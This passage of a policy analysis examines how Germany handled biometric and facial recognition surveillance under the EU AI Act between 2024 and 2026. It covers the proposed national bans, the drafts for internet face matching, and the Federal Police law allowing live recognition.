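Buschmann chose to praise the Act for its effect on fundamental rights. His few sentences could not cover everything in a very long law, and having jointly led the negotiations, he was unlikely to attack the result on the day of its approval. But he could have expressed regret that the Act did not ban live identification, as the Social Democrats had in December, since Germany had asked for a ban. Three weeks earlier Hahn, from his own party, had called the same text's biometric rules an attack on civil rights. The two verdicts are compatible if Buschmann thought the law was good on the whole but the police rules were bad, though none of his known statements suggest this. The simplest explanation is that he accepted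 a compromise and presented it in the best light, as ministers usually do.

### Did the Act prevent widespread surveillance?

Ruling out "nationwide" surveillance would still allow cameras that identified every passenger at every station in Berlin. Ruling out "widespread" surveillance is stricter, and that word is probably fairer to the German original, but either commitment is weaker than what the coalition had promised. The parties' 2021 agreement rejected blanket surveillance by ordinary video cameras, but it rejected biometric capture for surveillance purposes whether or not it was widespread.

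By the government's own standard, the claim is mostly right for live identification. Police may not run a permanent system that identifies everyone who walks past, and they may not use live identification at all in a country without a national law allowing it.

Patrick Breyer disagreed. To support his earlier warning that police could always find a reason to run the cameras, he pointed in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* to over 6,000 people wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences. This underrates the authorisation rule. A judge has to limit each search in time, place and persons, and the possibility that a wanted man might turn up at Südkreuz is not evidence that he will. A list of 6,000 would also be 20 times as long as the one in the trial and, by the same rough calculation as before, would have produced about 7,200 false alarms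 a day at that station. But the Act does not cap the number of authorisations or say how often police may renew one. In a country where judges or an administrative authority readily approve requests, something like what Breyer describes could develop gradually.

The Act has a larger gap outside Article 5, because it does not apply to national security activities, whoever carries them out. Maggiore and colleagues, who analysed minutes of the ambassadors' meetings, report that France insisted on this exemption and that several other governments supported it. They conclude that a state could use AI surveillance at a climate demonstration if the police cited national security. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer they interviewed, considers this exaggerated, because something the Act does not forbid may still be illegal under national and constitutional law. He is right that the exemption does not create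 any power, but it does mean that protection in this area comes from German courts and statutes, so the government could not credit the Act with it.

The claim is weakest for retrospective identification. Breyer's examples are stronger here, because trespassing and graffiti are crimes and the Act permits face searches for both. He also mentioned demonstrators, whom the police had used face recognition to find after the G20 summit in Hamburg. The Act does prohibit untargeted searches, and recital 95 adds that police should work with a closed set of lawfully acquired footage and must not end up conducting indiscriminate surveillance. A recital guides the courts but does not bind the police as an article does.

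More importantly, a search targeted at one person can still take biometric measurements of everyone on the recording. The police could lawfully run several hundred such searches a year on one station's video, each for a different offence. No single search would amount to widespread surveillance, but passengers would know that any of their journeys could be looked up for as long as the recordings exist. The FDP had wanted to rule out this kind of movement profile when Buschmann signed its motion in January 2020.

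## What Germany did with its freedom to be stricter, 2024 to 2026

### The campaign for a national ban

The AI Act lets member states adopt stricter rules, so the coalition could still have kept its promise in Germany, and in early 2024 this looked possible. The Left party motion *Anonymität erhalten* (Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, 2024) noted that several SPD, Green and FDP members of the Bundestag had publicly supported tighter national limits on biometric identification in public spaces.

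On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament adopted the Act, 17 organisations asked the Bundestag to ban all remote biometric identification in Germany. The signatories of the letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), included the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, the Catholic charity Caritas, football fans' support groups and LOAD, an association for liberal internet policy. They argued that a national ban was the obvious remedy now that a full European one had failed. They also wanted the democratic parties to leave as little opportunity as possible for the abuse of state power, especially in the political climate of the time. This argument applies even if the current police can be trusted, because a later government would inherit the equipment.

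The Left's motion followed a week later. In it, the party asked the government to propose a bill banning remote identification and emotion recognition in public spaces, and to work towards an EU-wide moratorium on both live and retrospective identification. Domscheit-Berg and colleagues considered the distinction between the two misleading, since both capture large numbers of people unconnected to the case. They wrote that a national ban would simply carry out the coalition agreement.

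In June the Bundestag held a hearing on a bill to amend the Federal Data Protection Act. The bill contained no such ban, but Simone Ruf of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation, and Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club wanted to add one. Ruf thought the data protection act was the right place because it already regulated biometric data and applied to companies, federal authorities and, provisionally, state authorities. This reach mattered because the AI Act's ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement, not private operators, and because most German police officers work for the states.

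Marx pointed to Saxony, where the police had used a surveillance system called PerIS that became widely known only after a parliamentary inquiry. According to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned*, PerIS scans number plates and the faces of drivers and passengers, reportedly with a delay of a few seconds. Saxony's data protection office said the police had not submitted the required impact assessment.

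The headline of heise online's *Data protection amendment* listed the police among the supporters of a ban on remote identification. That claim is based on one legal expert, Eike Richter of the Hamburg Police Academy, who had no constitutional objection to a ban and thought the constitution might even require one. He argued that German police already may not use remote identification unless a law permits it, but that this rule apparently had little effect, so an explicit ban would be better. He compared such a ban to the one on torture. His argument is useful to the campaigners, but it is not evidence that police forces wanted to give up the technology.

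According to heise online, the coalition agreed that it did not want to use the Act's loopholes for biometric surveillance. It never turned that agreement into a ban. In spring 2026 AlgorithmWatch and the Left were still asking for one, and within weeks of the hearing the interior ministry was planning new powers.

### Buschmann and the secret home searches

A draft law by Interior Minister Faeser that became public in August 2024 would have allowed the Federal Criminal Police Office to enter homes secretly and install spyware on computers and phones. Buschmann rejected this on social networks. "There will be no powers to secretly snoop into homes," he wrote, according to heise online's *Breaking a taboo*. He called the idea an absolute breach of taboo in a constitutional state and said any plans in this direction would come to nothing. Manuel Höferlin, the FDP's spokesman on interior affairs,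 said his party did not want a "Stasi 2.0", though he accepted that investigators needed strong tools.

The same draft would have allowed federal and state police to compare faces and other biometric data with publicly accessible data from the internet when searching for suspected terrorists and serious criminals. The power would also have covered contact persons, victims and witnesses, and characteristics such as movement and speech patterns.

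heise online considered this a breach of the coalition agreement as well, but quoted neither Buschmann nor Höferlin on it. Buschmann's refusal concerned secret entry into homes, so it would be wrong to present it as a rejection of the whole draft. It would be just as wrong to conclude that he approved of everything he did not attack.

### How internet face matching would work

Suppose the police have a screenshot of someone's face from a video of a violent attack but no name. Software compares the face with photographs on social networks and other public websites. A match may lead to an account, a name or a recent location.

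The interior ministry drew on the case of Daniela Klette, a former member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction. The police had sought her for 30 years. The Canadian journalist Michael Colborne had identified her using Facebook photographs and the commercial face search engine PimEyes. The police arrested her in February 2024. According to Biometric Update, the detectives' federation BDK argued that investigators could not be expected to avoid the internet while journalists searched it.

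This example is powerful, but it depends on a service of doubtful legality. Deutscher Bundestag's *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), a paper by parliament's research services, notes that European data protection authorities regard the way companies such as PimEyes and Clearview collect photographs as unlawful. A journalist's ability to use such a service may be a reason to enforce the law against it, but it does not by itself give the police a lawful way to do the same.

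The ministry said fears of mass surveillance were unfounded because the plan did not include live recognition in public spaces. No camera would scan passengers at a station, and each search would start with a particular person, but the software can find that person only by examining photographs of a great many other people. Konstantin von Notz, a deputy leader of the Green parliamentary group, replied that people do not give up their constitutional rights by using a social network. Many of those affected would not have posted the picture themselves, for instance if they appear in the background at a demonstration or a wedding.

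Von Notz also cited the coalition's rejection of biometric capture for surveillance purposes. Supporters could answer, as the government had in 2023, that looking for a suspect is investigation and not surveillance. The promise of anonymity on the internet is harder to reconcile with a tool that identifies people from unnamed photographs, because such a tool removes that anonymity.

### Whether the search needs a forbidden database

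The central legal dispute is whether the police can search the internet without the kind of scraped face database that Article 5 of the AI Act forbids. In September 2025 a technical report commissioned by AlgorithmWatch concluded that in practice they cannot. Parliament's research services examined the report's reasoning in January 2026.

Software can compare two photographs without a database, but to find one face among millions it needs a collection that someone has already gathered, converted into templates and indexed. Otherwise it would have to analyse every picture for each search. The report counted even temporary collections as databases, so deleting the pictures afterwards would not avoid the problem.

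The research services also considered several ways around this. A program could start collecting pictures only when the police make a request and delete them after comparison, but the results would take months or years, and the internet would change in the meantime. Restricting the search to a few websites would help less than expected, because a single platform can hold billions of images. Ordinary image search engines could narrow the search first, but they rely on text or superficial resemblance and would probably miss the person. The research services asked three other experts, who agreed that searching the whole internet without stored data was not feasible, the Deutscher Bundestag reported.

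This settles most of the technical dispute, but part of the legal dispute remains. According to the Left's summary of the paper in *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), the prohibition covers faces but not voices or movements. It also does not apply if the police build the database in a targeted investigation or without AI, or if they act for national security.

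The exception for systems without AI is probably of little use for faces. In a statement for AlgorithmWatch, *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue that extracting biometric patterns from so many pictures inevitably requires AI. National security might cover some terrorism cases, but hardly a robbery or an asylum application. A targeted search, for example of the accounts of a suspect's known friends, is more plausible. The critics therefore have a strong case against a police search engine for the whole internet, but a weaker one against a search of a few accounts.

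### The security package of autumn 2024

On 23 August 2024 a man killed three people with a knife at a festival in Solingen. The government announced a security package six days later, and Buschmann presented it with Faeser. The parliamentary groups of the three coalition parties, including the FDP's, then introduced the package's bills in the Bundestag.

The package included internet face matching. In Humanistische Union's *Haltung zeigen*, a letter to the Bundestag, 20 organisations objected that the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police would get it as a standard tool, not only for use against terrorism. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees could use it to establish someone's identity without suspicion of a crime. The organisations said the search would need huge face databases that Article 5 prohibited, and accused the coalition of breaking both passages of its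 agreement.

The migration office's power is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier position. In 2022 and 2023, the government justified retrospective identification by pointing to investigators who evaluate evidence. The migration office would instead search because an asylum seeker has no passport, which is not evidence of a crime.

The package was also a clear departure from the FDP's earlier position. In January 2020 Buschmann had signed the motion calling for a temporary European moratorium on applications like Clearview, but now his party's parliamentary group was sponsoring a bill that would let the state run comparable searches. One defense of the change is that a statute can limit the state's purposes, whereas Clearview serves its customers, though the people in the photographs would have their faces searched in either case.

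Buschmann shares political responsibility for a package he presented. But neither his presenting it nor his statements against home searches show whether he wanted the face-matching power, fought to restrict it or accepted it as part of a compromise after Solingen.

In October, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, blocked the anti-terrorism bill, which contained the police powers. Parliamentary groups had introduced the bill, so it reached the Bundesrat only after the Bundestag had passed it. The coalition's majority, which included the FDP, had therefore already approved the police powers. Buschmann left office a few weeks later when the coalition collapsed.

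### Frankfurt and the new drafts

The FDP lost all its seats in the February 2025 election. The agreement of the new coalition, formed by the conservative CDU/CSU and the SPD, included retrospective matching with internet data, including with the use of AI.

That summer the state of Hesse, acting on its own, began live recognition in the area around Frankfurt's main station. Vogtschmidt and colleagues describe this as the first regular use of automated remote identification in Germany and call it the breaking of a dam. Because policing is mainly a matter for the states, a promise by the federal government not to use the technology could not have prevented this, but a ban in the data protection act, like the one Ruf had proposed, might have done so.

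In March 2026 the interior and justice ministries published separate drafts that revived internet face matching. The interior ministry's draft would allow the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police to use it to avert dangers, and the migration office to use it for people without a valid passport. Buschmann's former ministry, the justice ministry, was now led by the Social Democrat Stefanie Hubig. Its draft would change the code of criminal procedure so that investigators could use face matching to identify or locate an accused person or a witness.

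Both drafts require the authorities to delete the data immediately after the comparison unless it provides a lead. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann consider this safeguard hollow because the authorities could send the data to public bodies or private companies that run the comparison for them, even outside the EU. They suspect that the ministries included this option because a search that deletes everything each time would not work. The technical findings make this plausible but don't prove it. Clearview is one of the companies that already have the necessary databases. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million, and the French, Greek and Italian authorities fined it €20 million each.

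The two authors also doubt that the list of offences in the code of criminal procedure will limit the searches to serious crime, because parliament regularly adds offences to it. In *KI für alle*, Jennissen (2026) still described such powers as plans in September 2026, and said they would turn the internet into a police database.

### The rejected ban and the European amendment

In March 2026 the Left had tried again, asking the government in a motion to ban live and retrospective identification in public spaces, to seek a European moratorium during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, and to examine how to stop services such as PimEyes. The party complained that the government's draft law implementing the AI Act contained no limits on remote identification.

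On 10 June the Bundestag's digital committee recommended rejecting the motion. The CDU/CSU and SPD voted against it, the Greens and the Left voted for it, and the far-right AfD abstained, although it said the motion would block useful security tools. The Greens wanted the implementing law to ban both forms of identification. The SPD argued that a bill already before parliament achieved the motion's central aims and that developments in Europe had made the motion obsolete, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026).

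If the SPD meant the implementing law, its answer is hard to reconcile with the Left's description of that law. The answer also differs greatly from the SPD's position during the negotiations, when its parliamentary group called biometric recognition in public spaces a red line.

The Digital Omnibus delayed the safeguards for retrospective identification, including the authorisation rule in Article 26. Until December 2027 at the earliest, protection against excessive searches of recordings has to come mainly from German law and existing data protection rules.

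### Live recognition by the Federal Police

The law that allowed live identification at federal level began as a general reform of the Federal Police Act, much of which dates from 1994. The Bundestag's interior committee added a clause on live identification in July 2026. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) contains the text of the clause.

The clause allows the Federal Police to compare live camera images with a file containing photographs and templates of

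- people responsible for an urgent danger to someone's life or to the security of the federation or a state;
- people whom specific facts suggest will commit certain terrorist offences in the foreseeable future;
- specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- specific missing people who appear to be in urgent danger of death or serious harm to their health.

This is narrower than Article 5, which also permits searches for people suspected of past offences. The Federal Police could not use the clause to look for an armed robber at Südkreuz just because of the robbery. They would need to show, for example, that he was an urgent danger to someone's life. The rule on missing people is also stricter than the Act.

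A local court must order each search and specify the person, the place, the duration and the software. In an urgent case, senior police officials can issue the order themselves, but they must apply to the court within 24 hours. If the court does not confirm the order within 24 hours, the order lapses and the police must delete the data collected. An order lasts at most 72 hours. The court may extend it by up to 72 hours at a time while the conditions persist, and the clause sets no limit on the number of extensions.

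Two trained officers must check each match separately, though one is enough in an emergency. The Südkreuz trial never tested this human check. The software may not access stored recordings, and the police may not link the file to other databases or hire anyone else to run the comparison. The ban on outsourcing contrasts sharply with the internet-matching drafts of the same year.

These limits would keep false alarms low if few orders were in force. A rough calculation from the Südkreuz figures gives about 1.2 false alarms a day at the station for each person on the list, so 20 simultaneous orders would produce about 24 a day. But even a 72-hour search for one person would involve scanning faces in about 318,000 passages through the station. The FDP's old objection to scanning people without specific cause would therefore still apply.

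The police must record the number of false alarms. Two years after a system goes into operation, an evaluation with a scientific institution is to start, covering the system's effectiveness and its effects on fundamental rights. That is better than relying on the 2018 trial, although it will start only after the cameras are already in use.

Another new clause lets software detect weapons, suspicious movements and helpless people without identifying anyone. The FDP's 2020 motion had accepted such software. The SPD's parliamentary group welcomed the reform as a whole in *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub* (2026), saying it would make stations safer.

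The Bundestag voted for the law on 10 July, but nobody established whether it had received the required 316 votes, a majority of all members. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* reports that members voted by standing up and that, according to the investigative outlet Correctiv, video showed fewer than 316 present. The Bundestag repeated the final vote on 25 September, and abgeordnetenwatch's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) records 322 votes for the law, 134 against and 118 abstentions.

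The opposition came mainly from the Greens and the Left. The FDP no longer had a vote, and neither Biometric Update nor abgeordnetenwatch quotes Buschmann or his party on the law.

The Bundesrat approved the law on the same day, according to Abendzeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). That completed the parliamentary procedure, but a German law takes effect only after the federal president signs it and the Federal Law Gazette publishes it. It is uncertain whether this had happened by early December 2026. Once the law is in force, the Federal Police will still need a registered system and an impact assessment under the AI Act before they can search for anyone in real time.
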